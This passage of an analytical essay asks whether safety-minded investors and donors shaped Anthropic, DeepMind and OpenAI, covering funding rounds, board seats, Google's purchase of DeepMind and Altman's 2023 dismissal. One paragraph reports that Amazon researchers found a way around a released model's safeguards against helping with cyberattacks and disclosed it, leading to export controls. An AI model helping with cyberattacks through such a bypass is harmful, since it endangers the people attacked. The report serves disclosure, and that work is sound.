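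Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Amodei discussed the Pentagon dispute with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and that the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives. Investors told the company that they supported it but wanted it to find a solution. They were mostly worried that it would lose business customers. Some complained to Reuters that Amodei had antagonised officials instead of cultivating them, and one person briefed on the dispute called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

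Anthropic had not dropped either restriction when the report came out. Some investors thought Amodei would alienate staff, and the many consumers who had taken up Claude because of his stand, if he appeared to give in. If they were right, employees and customers had more influence than some of the largest shareholders. A safety-minded investor who told Amodei to hold firm would have been urging him to do what he had already chosen to do. The episode also suggests that taking a pushy investor's place prevents less harm than one might expect, at least where the founders feel strongly and their staff agree with them.

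The commercial investors did not all want the same thing either. Mathews (2026) spoke to six of them for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money. Mathews expected the largest investors to have more influence than the roughly 270 others, some of whom had invested through special-purpose vehicles and had no direct relationship with the company.

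### Refusing money and speaking out

Economists, following Albert Hirschman, distinguish between "exit", which for a shareholder means selling, and "voice", which means trying to change the company from within. At a listed company, the threat of exit can discipline managers because heavy selling lowers the share price, including the value of the managers' own shares. This hardly applies to a small shareholder in a private company. There is no public price to push down, the company can often block a sale, and any buyer is likely to care less about safety than the seller.

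Refusing to join the next round is a milder form of exit. It can hurt the company, since new investors may wonder why somebody who knows it well has stopped buying. But refusing has little effect if plenty of others want to invest, and it leaves the investor with a smaller percentage of the company.

The displacement argument also makes this threat hard to believe. Investors who say they bought in to keep out someone worse have a reason to keep buying, because any place they give up may go to that worse investor, and the founders can see this too. To make the threat credible, investors would have to say in advance what conduct would make them leave, and mean it even if a less scrupulous investor was waiting to replace them.

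Public criticism may work better, because it can damage the reputation for safety that a lab uses to recruit. A respected backer who said the company had broken its promises would get attention from its staff and from journalists. But investors may have signed confidentiality agreements, and they stand to lose money if the criticism succeeds. In the discussion of Wei Dai's refusal, one commenter said that investors who speak badly of a company are excluded from its later funding rounds.

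During the Pentagon dispute, many of Anthropic's prominent backers said nothing in public. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that one investor said Anthropic had asked them to keep quiet, and that another was afraid of inflaming matters. Their silence shows how readily a large investor will put a business relationship ahead of a public statement. It is not proof that Anthropic suppresses criticism, because these investors were being asked to defend the company. Several smaller investors gave Mathews their opinions on the record, perhaps because they had less to lose, but there is no sign that this changed anything.

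### Why replaceable investors have little leverage

Displacement and influence are in tension because an investor has little leverage over a lab that can easily replace their money, but money the lab can't replace helps it move faster.

A lab will concede to an investor no more than it would lose by turning to the next-best one. Suppose a lab wants to raise $100 million. A safety-minded investor offers it for 10% of the company, which values the whole at $1 billion, and the next-best investor wants 12%. Losing the safety-minded investor would cost the existing owners two percentage points, or about $20 million. They might accept conditions costing up to that much, such as paying for outside tests, but they would reject a delay that cost them $50 million. If the next-best investor also asked for 10%, they would have no financial reason to accept any condition.

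The displacement premise is true in this example, and the safety-minded investor still has some leverage. But they get it by accepting a smaller stake than the market would have given them. If they accept the worse price and ask for nothing in return, they have given the lab's owners a $20 million gift.

If nobody else will invest, the lab may agree to almost any condition, but the investor could also leave it $100 million short by staying out. Investing is better only if the conditions reduce risk by more than that shortage would. This is possible. For example, requiring outsiders to test every model might cost a lab 2% of its budget and prevent much more harm than a 2% smaller budget would. The investor could then reasonably argue that they traded some acceleration for some safety, but could no longer claim that the money made no difference.

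Investors can avoid this tension by finding founders who want careful backers for their own reasons. If Tallinn is right that Anthropic's founders were avoiding venture capital, they valued him for more than his money, which could have given him leverage even though the money was replaceable. However, founders who choose investors this way already agree with much of what those investors would ask for, so the investors have less to change. The investors can still make a difference when the founders are undecided or disagree with each other.

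Some rights come with an investor's place in the round, whoever the investor is. By custom, young companies often give their lead investor a board seat. The founders may see this as a small concession because they expect to get on with the investor and the hard decisions are years away. A safety-minded investor who leads the round gets the seat without having to be irreplaceable, and a less scrupulous one would have got the same seat. The displacement argument is strongest here, because keeping someone else out of the boardroom is worth something even if the careful investor is a fairly passive director. It may be worth something even if the investor declines the seat, as Tallinn did, provided that the founders do not then give it to a venture capitalist. But the benefit lasts only as long as the right does, and later investors often ask founders to cancel rights they granted readily in an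 earlier round.

Influence can also rest on trust. A founder who has known an investor for ten years may ask for their opinion before a difficult release, even if many other people are offering money. This kind of influence is probably quite common, but outsiders can hardly measure it. However, a founder who trusts an investor's judgement might have asked for it without the investment, just as safety researchers advise labs without owning shares. The investment matters only to the extent that it leads to conversations the two would not otherwise have had, and the founder can still ignore the advice.

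### Computing power and future money

Large later investors can have great influence without any votes, because the lab depends on what they will supply next. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it had on hand. Very few companies can provide data centres and specialised chips on that scale, and a lab can't move its training to a new supplier quickly. Anthropic could easily have found another investor to take Tallinn's share of the Series A, but it would find replacing Amazon or Google far harder.

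The same company is often a supplier, shareholder and lender. Broadcom sells computing equipment to Anthropic and offers financing to help pay for it. Zinner reported that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026. After Google's purchase that month, Anthropic could still request another $10 billion from Google under their financing agreement, but only if it met certain conditions. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, some instalments of Amazon's commitment of up to $33 billion depend on milestones. Conditional promises like these give an investor the same "soft power" that Amodei feared from the Gulf funds.

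The partners the FTC studied also required labs to spend a large part of the investment on the partners' cloud services. By the time of the report, Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company listed the chance of a large spending commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another noted that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its lab ran out of money. That option makes it easier for a partner to walk away. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, went further in November 2023, saying that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft could carry on the work because "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

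This leverage tends to favour growth. A cloud company earns more when a lab trains bigger models and sells more use of them, and it wants new models on its own platform as soon as they are available anywhere. A long pause would leave expensive chips idle. Amazon also depends on Anthropic, which is the biggest user of its Trainium chips, as Albergotti pointed out, and a lab with several suppliers can play them off against each other. Neither limit on a supplier's power helps a small shareholder who wants the lab to slow down.

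Large investors do sometimes push towards caution. In June 2026 Amazon researchers tested Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released, and found a way around its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw, and *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also mentioned it on a call with White House officials and then spoke to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic had to withdraw its most powerful models for a time.

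Jassy may not have intended that result, since he had stressed to Bessent that other labs' models worried him too. Amazon also did not need its shares to bring it about. The shares were non-voting, and Amazon's researchers were testing a model that Anthropic had already released. Amazon had a team that could find the flaw within days and a chief executive who already had a call scheduled with the White House, and few small shareholders have either.

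## What did safety-minded investors gain at DeepMind?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Tallinn and Elon Musk, who both thought such AI could be extremely dangerous, bought shares in its early years. They held those shares only until Google bought the company in 2014, so we can use more than a decade of DeepMind's later history to see how much of a shareholder's influence lasts after the sale.

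### Why Tallinn and Musk invested

Tallinn was worried about AI before DeepMind existed. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, in 2007 he came across an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who predicted that AI more intelligent than people would bring human civilisation to an end. Tallinn spent most of a year reading Yudkowsky's other writings, then met him for four hours and gave $5,000 to his institute. Kahn (2020) writes instead, in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, that investing in DeepMind first alarmed Tallinn. The earlier date is better supported, since Semafor also puts the meeting with Yudkowsky in March 2009. The order matters because if Tallinn became worried only after investing, he can't have invested to keep out people who weren't worried.

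In a LessWrong thread, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn objected that he had not taken part in the first funding round. His investment fund joined the Series B and Series C and ended up with only about 1% of the company. He also sat on the board.

He said on Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, that he wants such investments to keep out investors who don't care and to give him "a voice in a company". He added that he tries not to speed the companies up, and so is always a small investor. This fits DeepMind better than Anthropic, where he led the first round. But he was talking about AI companies in general, roughly ten years after the DeepMind sale, and people tend to describe their past motives as clearer than they were.

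Musk seems to have had a more modest aim. He told CNBC in 2014, a few months after the sale, that he had invested in DeepMind because he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on" in AI, not to make a profit, as Shen (2017) recalled in Fortune. When the interviewers asked what he could do about the dangers, he said he didn't know. An investor with this aim only needs the shares to provide information that outsiders lack, and doesn't have to displace anybody or change the company's behaviour.

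Neither man is likely to have kept out a less scrupulous investor. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, also backed DeepMind, and his foundation gave $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. If Tallinn's fund had not bought its 1%, Thiel or Musk could have bought it, and both took the risks of AI seriously enough to give money to people working on them. There also may not have been many other willing investors. Thiel compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia, according to a Substack *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind. If most investors felt the same way, Tallinn's money may have added to DeepMind's funding without displacing anyone else's, which would be a small harm at 1%.

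### What the sale did

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, after DeepMind's reported talks with Facebook ended without a deal. Press estimates of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million. At those prices, a 1% stake was worth about $4 million to $6.5 million.

When a buyer takes over a company completely, the old shareholders get money and the buyer gets every right that came with the shares. The sale ends an investor's influence immediately, whereas dilution reduces it over several years. Startup contracts usually require small shareholders to sell once the holders of a large enough majority have agreed, so a 1% holder who wanted to keep the shares and the influence probably could not have kept them.

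Tallinn's fund held its stake for less than four years, and the DeepMind decisions he would have cared about most came later. AlphaGo, the program that made the company famous by beating professional Go players, came in 2015. The race to release chatbots began at the end of 2022, almost nine years after the sale. Buying shares early is cheap and may bring a board seat, but the dangerous decisions are likely to come late, and DeepMind's early investors had sold their shares by then.

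Google needed the owners' agreement to the sale, so they could ask for something in return, and they got some promises. *Googles deepmind acquisition might be about search not robots*, Techyes' copy of a report in The Verge, cites the news site The Information for the claim that DeepMind made the deal conditional on a joint ethics board, which would set rules for what Google could do with the technology. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, also wrote that DeepMind had insisted on the board, and wondered what the company could be so worried about. The other known conditions were that DeepMind would keep a degree of independence and stay in London.

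These accounts credit DeepMind. Suleyman pressed Google harder than DeepMind's other leaders did for a board to oversee ethics and safety, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's book. Tallinn was a director and may well have encouraged him, but that is a guess, as is any role for Musk. Founders who cared about safety had their own reasons to ask for an ethics board. If they would have asked without encouragement from investors, the conditions of sale are evidence of what careful founders can get from a buyer, but only weak evidence about careful shareholders.

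### The ethics board

Google set up an ethics board after buying DeepMind, but neither company would say who was on it. Outsiders therefore could not check whether its members were independent or whether it had ever stopped Google from doing anything.

Even if the ethics board had been well designed, Google's promise would have been hard to enforce. Google had made it to a company that it then owned, and as sole shareholder it was unlikely to sue itself. The former shareholders could perhaps have complained that Google had broken a term of the sale, but they already had their money and would have struggled to show that a weak ethics board had cost them anything. Only the founders and their researchers still had real leverage, since they could resign and Google had bought the company largely to get them.

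An investor who wanted the promise to last would have needed someone outside Google with the right to enforce it, such as an independent trustee with a veto over certain uses of the technology. Google might have refused such a term or offered a lower price. The other shareholders would then have had to give up money for safety, and an investor with a 1% stake could not have forced them to.

### DeepMind's attempt to become more independent

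DeepMind's managers later tried to regain some of the control the founders had sold. They negotiated with Google for more independence, proposing options that included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups. Google ended the talks in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

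Seven years earlier, DeepMind had asked for a joint board that would make rules for Google. It got a board with a majority of Google executives that would examine DeepMind. The managers' attempt also suggests that they did not think the 2014 conditions protected them well enough. The two companies were still arguing about ethical oversight, among other things, according to another Verge report copied by Techyes.

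The same report shows why Google had more bargaining power. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, more than the highest estimate of what Google had paid for the company. Google was covering the losses and wanted DeepMind's research to earn money, for instance by improving the battery life of Android phones. Hassabis and his colleagues were famous and very hard to replace, but they could not easily leave an owner who was spending that much on them every year. The safety-minded investors from the early rounds didn't have enough money to offer them an alternative.

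The promise of independence had some value. DeepMind operated largely on its own for nine years, until 2023, according to Sifted. It had Google's money and computers, and the freedom to do long-term research on safety, protein folding and much else. But the arrangement also suited Google, which got a respected research lab, so we can't tell how much of the freedom was due to the promise.

It ended when competition became fierce. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI lab. In Palladium's 2019 interview *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*, Tallinn had said that Google Brain had no safety researchers and that, from what he heard, its culture was effectively against talking about safety. So Google combined the lab he had invested in with one he thought much worse. But it put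 Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, and a founder who had worried about safety for years may have been the best person for the job. By then Hassabis was describing competition in military terms, telling Mallaby "This is wartime" and casting OpenAI and Microsoft as the invaders.

### Did the investors get what they wanted?

Tallinn wanted a voice at DeepMind, and he had one for a time as a director. It is much harder to find anything DeepMind did because of it. The best evidence available is his own remarks to Palladium, which are mixed. He vouched for the competence of DeepMind's safety researchers and said he talked to them a lot. But he thought OpenAI was in a much better position to use such people, because its founders had been concerned about safety from the start, "whereas DeepMind tacked this capability on later".

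Tallinn had been a shareholder and director of DeepMind and had no shares in OpenAI. If his presence on the board had made safety central to DeepMind in its early years, he would presumably have rated DeepMind higher. This is a single comparison, and it is too favorable to OpenAI, which Amodei and several colleagues left within two years, partly because they doubted its commitment to safety. Still, it suggests that the founders' priorities mattered more than having one worried investor.

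The interview also shows that Tallinn still had access to DeepMind's researchers five years after losing his stake. Investing may have had a lasting benefit by introducing him to people he would not otherwise have met. But it is hard to credit the shares with much of this access, because he got similar access at OpenAI without investing. Semafor reports that he offered to pay for safety research there and met regularly with Amodei and others.

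Tallinn also wanted to avoid accelerating the companies he invested in. His 1% stake, bought over two rounds, can't have made DeepMind grow much faster. But he couldn't limit what a later owner would contribute, and the sale to Google did speed up DeepMind's growth, because it gave the lab access to Google's computers and paid for losses that no ordinary investor would have tolerated for long.

If an indifferent venture fund had held the 1% and the board seat instead of Tallinn, the founders would probably still have demanded an ethics board and Google would probably still have bought the company. But the fund might have pushed harder for a high price and cared less about the conditions, or even preferred a buyer who offered none. A careful director had the best chance of doing some good by influencing the choice of buyer and the terms of the sale. Tallinn may have done so, but outsiders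 know nothing about the boardroom conversations that would show it. After the sale in January 2014, it would have made no difference whether he or the fund had owned the shares.

Musk's shares may have helped him monitor DeepMind, but they gave him no way to act on what he saw, and Google's purchase put the lab under the control of someone he came to distrust. He then helped found and fund OpenAI as a rival. According to Fortune (2026), he testified in April 2026, while suing OpenAI, that its founding went back to a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist". Musk had an obvious interest in how the jury saw OpenAI's origins, so his account should be read with some caution. If it is roughly right, though, the biggest effect that a worried DeepMind shareholder had on AI came from helping to start a competitor after he had lost his stake.

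## What did a philanthropic board seat change at OpenAI?

OpenAI, the rival to DeepMind that Musk helped to start in 2015, began as a nonprofit with no shares to sell, so a funder who wanted a say in its decisions had to get it through a donation. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

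Open Philanthropy made a grant instead of buying equity, so it got no claim on OpenAI's profits, nothing it could sell later, and no vote except Karnofsky's. It also did not claim to be keeping out a worse donor. The grant still tests the influence premise, under better conditions than most investors could hope for. A charity's directors owe their duties to its mission instead of to shareholders, Karnofsky had an explicit brief to work on safety, and no later funding round could dilute his vote.

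### What Open Philanthropy hoped to get

OpenAI had first approached the foundation about money for safety research, and the foundation replied with this larger proposal. The foundation wrote that its case "hinges on" the partnership more than on anything OpenAI would do with the money. It saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two labs most likely to matter if AI powerful enough to remake society arrived within 20 years, and it wanted a close relationship with one of them.

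Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for high-quality basic research, careful study of future policy problems, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Open Philanthropy had earlier disagreed with OpenAI's enthusiasm for distributing AI as widely as possible, because labs might one day need to keep a breakthrough secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreements with OpenAI, though it would not have been surprised by new ones.

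The foundation also planned to assess each year whether the partnership had made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", whether OpenAI was still among the leading labs, and how far the foundation and OpenAI agreed about risk. After three years, it would review in more depth whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Karnofsky's involvement was helping it become one.

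These are sensible questions, but none of them covers whether $30 million would help OpenAI build dangerous technology sooner. An investor who says the money makes no difference has at least considered that possibility. The grant page does not discuss it, and describes general support for OpenAI as "likely beneficial on its own". A critic on the EA Forum later called this the most important omission.

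Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably made Karnofsky a better informed director than a stranger, but they also gave him personal reasons to think well of OpenAI. They also make it harder to say what the seat added, because he could have made the case for alignment research to Amodei at home without the $30 million.

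### Would OpenAI have found the money anyway?

Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy with his wife, discussed this question on the EA Forum after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have got going without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought the lab would most likely have run low on money sooner, and so would have moved up its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm. Alternatively, the original backers might have given more. He was sceptical that the grant had sped OpenAI up and hoped it had slowed the lab down.

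Most critics' arguments didn't depend on the 0% figure being wrong. One replied that they were imagining an OpenAI with less money, or one that had to accept worse terms, rather than a world without OpenAI.

Emails released in Musk's lawsuit suggest that a shortage of money did not determine when OpenAI turned to investors. This undercuts the hope, similar to the displacement argument, that charitable money in 2017 slowed things down by delaying OpenAI's turn to investors, who could supply far more. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows the founders negotiating over shares in a for-profit company by August 2017, five months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant. In December 2018 Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, told Musk that it had enough money for about two years even if it grew aggressively, though he may have been counting on money from investors he had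 been courting since the spring. Still, the founders wanted a for-profit arm because they expected to need billions, and $30 million more or less would not have changed that.

If Open Philanthropy paid its $30 million grant in full, it supplied more than a fifth of the money OpenAI's nonprofit raised. The nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). The grant was 3% of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI had announced.

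Open Philanthropy's share of the cash may have been even larger early on. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces November 2017 notes by Greg Brockman, another co-founder, in which Musk complains that he had supplied 70% of the cash and that people named on the website had contributed nothing. Musk has been known to exaggerate, and OpenAI published the notes to defend itself in court. But if the 70% figure is right and he had given about $38 million by then, all the other donors together had given about $16 million, and Open Philanthropy's first $10 million would have been most of that. This makes it harder to believe that the original backers would have given more if Open Philanthropy had not contributed.

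In the same notes, Brockman put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at no more than $150 million and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". This helps Moskovitz's case, because although the foundation was paying a good part of OpenAI's bills, Brockman didn't think a lack of money was holding the lab back at the time.

One critic offered a different reason to think that the grant mattered, which is that research is partly luck. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a very large investor. On those invented numbers, the roughly $105 million that OpenAI raised from other donors would give it a 65% chance of producing at least one such model. Another $30 million would raise that chance to 74%, which is a large increase for one donor to provide.

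The reply was that a lab about to run out of money only needs to raise the next $30 million, at whatever valuation it can get, and doesn't need a model worth $1 billion to an investor. Investors had kept funding Vicarious, another pure research lab, based on a good story and smaller milestones. Brockman's report to Musk in January 2018 supports this. He wrote that the people he had been talking to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

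OpenAI could presumably have replaced Open Philanthropy as a donor. The best evidence is that it replaced Musk, its largest donor. In September 2017 Musk said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the founders committed to staying, and in February 2018 he left the board. By March 2019 OpenAI had a for-profit arm and a first round of investment led by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year. Unlike donors, these investors could earn up to 100 times their money.

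Nobody has evidence this good for Anthropic's Series A, because no major backer withdrew from it. The OpenAI evidence is still imperfect, because by 2019 the lab had two more years of donor-funded results to show investors.

### Why would a lab give a seat away?

Critics also asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it could raise the money elsewhere. They saw this as a sign that its alternatives might have been worse than Moskovitz believed. He answered that young organisations routinely give seats to their major backers and think little of it. As he remembered it, Altman wasn't offering the seat to close a deal and would not have minded much if Open Philanthropy had said no.

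This fits startup custom and suggests that the seat was a real opportunity, available cheaply for a short time. It also suggests that Altman did not expect the new director to get in his way.

Ben Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that if $30 million was trivial to a lab with $1 billion in pledges, OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He thought a newcomer wondering which organisations were serious about safety would see OpenAI among the grantees and conclude that it was one of them.

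Commenters under his post objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and plenty of talent and did not need anyone's endorsement. One said they had never met anyone who trusted OpenAI more because of the grant. Another pointed out that pledged money is not yet available to spend, so $30 million might be a larger share of the lab's usable funds than it looked. Brockman's notes suggest this commenter was right.

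Ben Hoffman argued that the grant did some harm whatever its size, and that the board seat had to make up for it. If the sum was large for OpenAI, the foundation was substantially expanding a lab that he thought made AI more dangerous, and if it was small, the foundation was mostly lending its name.

Even if the explanation lies between the two, and OpenAI simply liked having Karnofsky around, it could have asked for his advice for free. The money and the public announcement must therefore have done something for one side or the other.

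The harm from endorsement may well have been bigger than the harm from the money. A supporter of the grant, writing on the EA Forum in 2023, thought that people from the effective altruism movement who joined OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He didn't think the grant had caused most of them to join. But if the grant accounted for even 2% of their effect, it brought the technology forward by four days to three weeks through them, which is not obviously less than the effect of the money.

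### Karnofsky's four years on the board

There is very little public evidence of what Karnofsky did with the seat. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to think about them. Moskovitz added that there might be legal limits on what anyone could say, and that a single director's effect is hard to establish. One forum user recalled someone at Open Philanthropy saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that confidentiality agreements kept her from describing them.

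That may all be true, but outsiders can't tell a director who quietly prevented disasters from one who was listened to politely and changed nothing. The foundation's first review question, about concrete differences, was the right one, and the public still has no detailed answer to it.

The emails contain one account of Karnofsky using money as leverage. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, told Musk about a conversation with Altman. She wrote that "Holden" was annoyed about the plan to create a for-profit and might give a more substantial sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman had mentioned $100 million. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* takes "Holden" to be Karnofsky, which is the obvious reading. The account is third-hand, and Zilis noted that Karnofsky had not firmly committed.

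If the offer was real, it was a good attempt, because it came from a director, was conditional, and was more than three times the original grant. OpenAI remained a pure nonprofit for another year and a half, though that had more to do with the founders' quarrel with Musk over control. It then created the for-profit arm anyway, with Karnofsky still on the board, since $100 million could not match the billions that investors might supply.

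Karnofsky may have had more success in shaping the company's structure. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board controlled the company, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors had to sign a statement that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole investment. A safety-minded director would have wanted these terms, but the founders say they wanted them too, and nothing in the emails connects Karnofsky to any of them.

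The board seat also didn't give Karnofsky full knowledge of OpenAI. According to a critic on LessWrong, somebody asked him in 2022 about agreements that forbade departing OpenAI staff to criticise the company. He replied that he had not signed one and didn't know whether OpenAI used them. He had left the board the year before, but had spent four years on it with responsibility for governance.

Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he counted the OpenAI grant neither among Open Philanthropy's better grants nor among its worse ones. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad in itself. But he thought OpenAI had set some useful precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whichever company would have existed in its place. That last point is a version of the founders' argument, and it would be just as true if Open Philanthropy had never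 given OpenAI anything.

Others have been much more enthusiastic. The supporter who worried about recruitment nonetheless called it quite likely the best grant the foundation had ever made, because it had led OpenAI to put more emphasis on alignment. He wrote that if the grant made the AI race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, it would be an amazingly good trade, but he immediately added that the true speed-up was probably far more than 0.001%. The person he was arguing with guessed that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the 5% did good, then admitted that a decent counterargument could reverse this opinion. Neither had any measurement of how much the seat increased OpenAI's work on alignment, so the 5% was also a guess.

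A third commenter saw a more concrete sign that the grant had been worthwhile in OpenAI's July 2023 promise to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on alignment over the next four years. But, as someone replied, the computing power used to train leading models had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fifth of what OpenAI had in 2023 would be less than 0.1% of what it had in 2027. OpenAI also disbanded the team responsible for the work within a year. And Karnofsky had left two years before the promise, so crediting him requires a long chain of influence that nobody has traced.

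### Who inherited the seat

Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to start Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, which had disclosed their relationship as a possible source of bias, lost its seat as a result.

Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy researcher, joined the board that year. One observer has speculated that Karnofsky recommended her, which seems likely enough, but the grant page mentions no right to name a successor. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and the other director usually considered safety-minded, joined in November 2018, and no grant is known to have secured her seat. She testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure, according to Piedmont Exedra.

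Toner and McCauley then gained voting power by accident. The board had nine members in 2021, but Reid Hoffman, Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd all left during 2023, and OpenAI did not replace them. This raised Toner and McCauley's combined share of the vote from two in nine to two in six. Unlike a shareholder's percentage, which tends to fall over time, a director's share of the vote can rise or fall.

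### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss him: Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo (who runs the website Quora) and Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI's chief scientist). The other two directors were Altman and Brockman.

Four votes is the smallest possible majority on a six-member board, so the vote would have failed if someone loyal to Altman had held Toner's seat. If the 2017 grant is the reason Toner was on the board, it contributed a decisive vote to the most drastic action any lab's board has taken, and no other safety-minded funder can claim anything comparable.

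But safety was only part of the reason. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever testified he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year beforehand. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. The outside directors acted on complaints from senior staff, and without them there would probably have been no vote for Toner to decide.

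Altman's removal lasted five days. Brockman resigned at once. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and investors pressed the board to take him back. Microsoft's Nadella mediated. Sutskever withdrew his support for the removal, and Altman returned on 22 November. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

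Neither the staff nor the investors had any legal power over the board, and the investors had signed documents saying that the mission came before their money. But OpenAI could not operate without its employees or train models without Microsoft's computers. Many employees held shares that would be worth very little if the company collapsed. Sutskever had $4 billion in vested shares at the time, according to TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*. Nothing shows that the shares changed his mind, and he held them when he voted against Altman. Money very likely influenced the workforce as a whole.

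The board had all the formal authority a safety-minded funder could want, and it still lost. A director can dismiss a chief executive only if enough people with influence accept the dismissal. The board gave staff very little explanation, which probably weakened its position, because employees who might have sympathised did not know what Altman was supposed to have done. By then some at OpenAI also distrusted effective altruism. Bankman-Fried's conviction earlier that month had added to this distrust, some of which extended to Toner because of where she had worked.

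The view that the seat was never worth much benefits from hindsight. A defender of the grant pointed out that prediction markets had given Altman a real chance of staying out, and that if he had, critics would hardly call the influence underwhelming. Altman also seemed unsure how it would end. Fortune (2026) reports that during those five days he asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered "Sam this is very bad." A critic replied that Open Philanthropy knew OpenAI far better than the average bettor and should have foreseen how weak the board would be in a fight. That seems a little harsh for a decision made in 2017, when OpenAI had no investors and no large partner to depend on.

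Other critics thought the grant was reasonable and the failure came later. One wrote that people worried about AI risk held something like half the outside influence on OpenAI's board at the start of 2023 and none of it a year later. The day after Altman's dismissal, a commenter on the EA Forum feared that he and Brockman would either start a less careful lab or return to OpenAI and get rid of the safety-focused directors. They returned, and those directors left the board. The attempt to use the seat's greatest power therefore ended whatever smaller influence it still had, such as the chance to ask awkward questions about the next model.

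### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI then began changing the structure that had let four people dismiss its chief executive. Investors also disliked this structure because it capped their returns and few of them fully understood it. When SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to invest $40 billion in April 2025, it made part of the money conditional on a change, according to *The OpenAI governance transition*. SoftBank could offer hundreds of times as much for this change as Karnofsky, who had reportedly offered perhaps $100 million to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

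The original plan would have left the nonprofit with about 10–20% of the company and no control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, objected. Under the deal completed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of a new public benefit corporation. A safety and security committee can veto the release of any model. The foundation also received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more if OpenAI's value rises tenfold within 15 years, according to *OpenAI*, 80,000 Hours' interview with the campaigner Tyler Whitmer. By 2026 its holding had fallen to 22.5%, slightly less than Microsoft's.

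The attorneys general obtained lasting rights to meet the foundation's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and to receive 21 days' notice from OpenAI of any change that might weaken their oversight. It is unclear whether the committee will ever use its veto. The foundation's board and the company's board have almost the same members, so most of the people who would stop a profitable release are also responsible for the company's profits.

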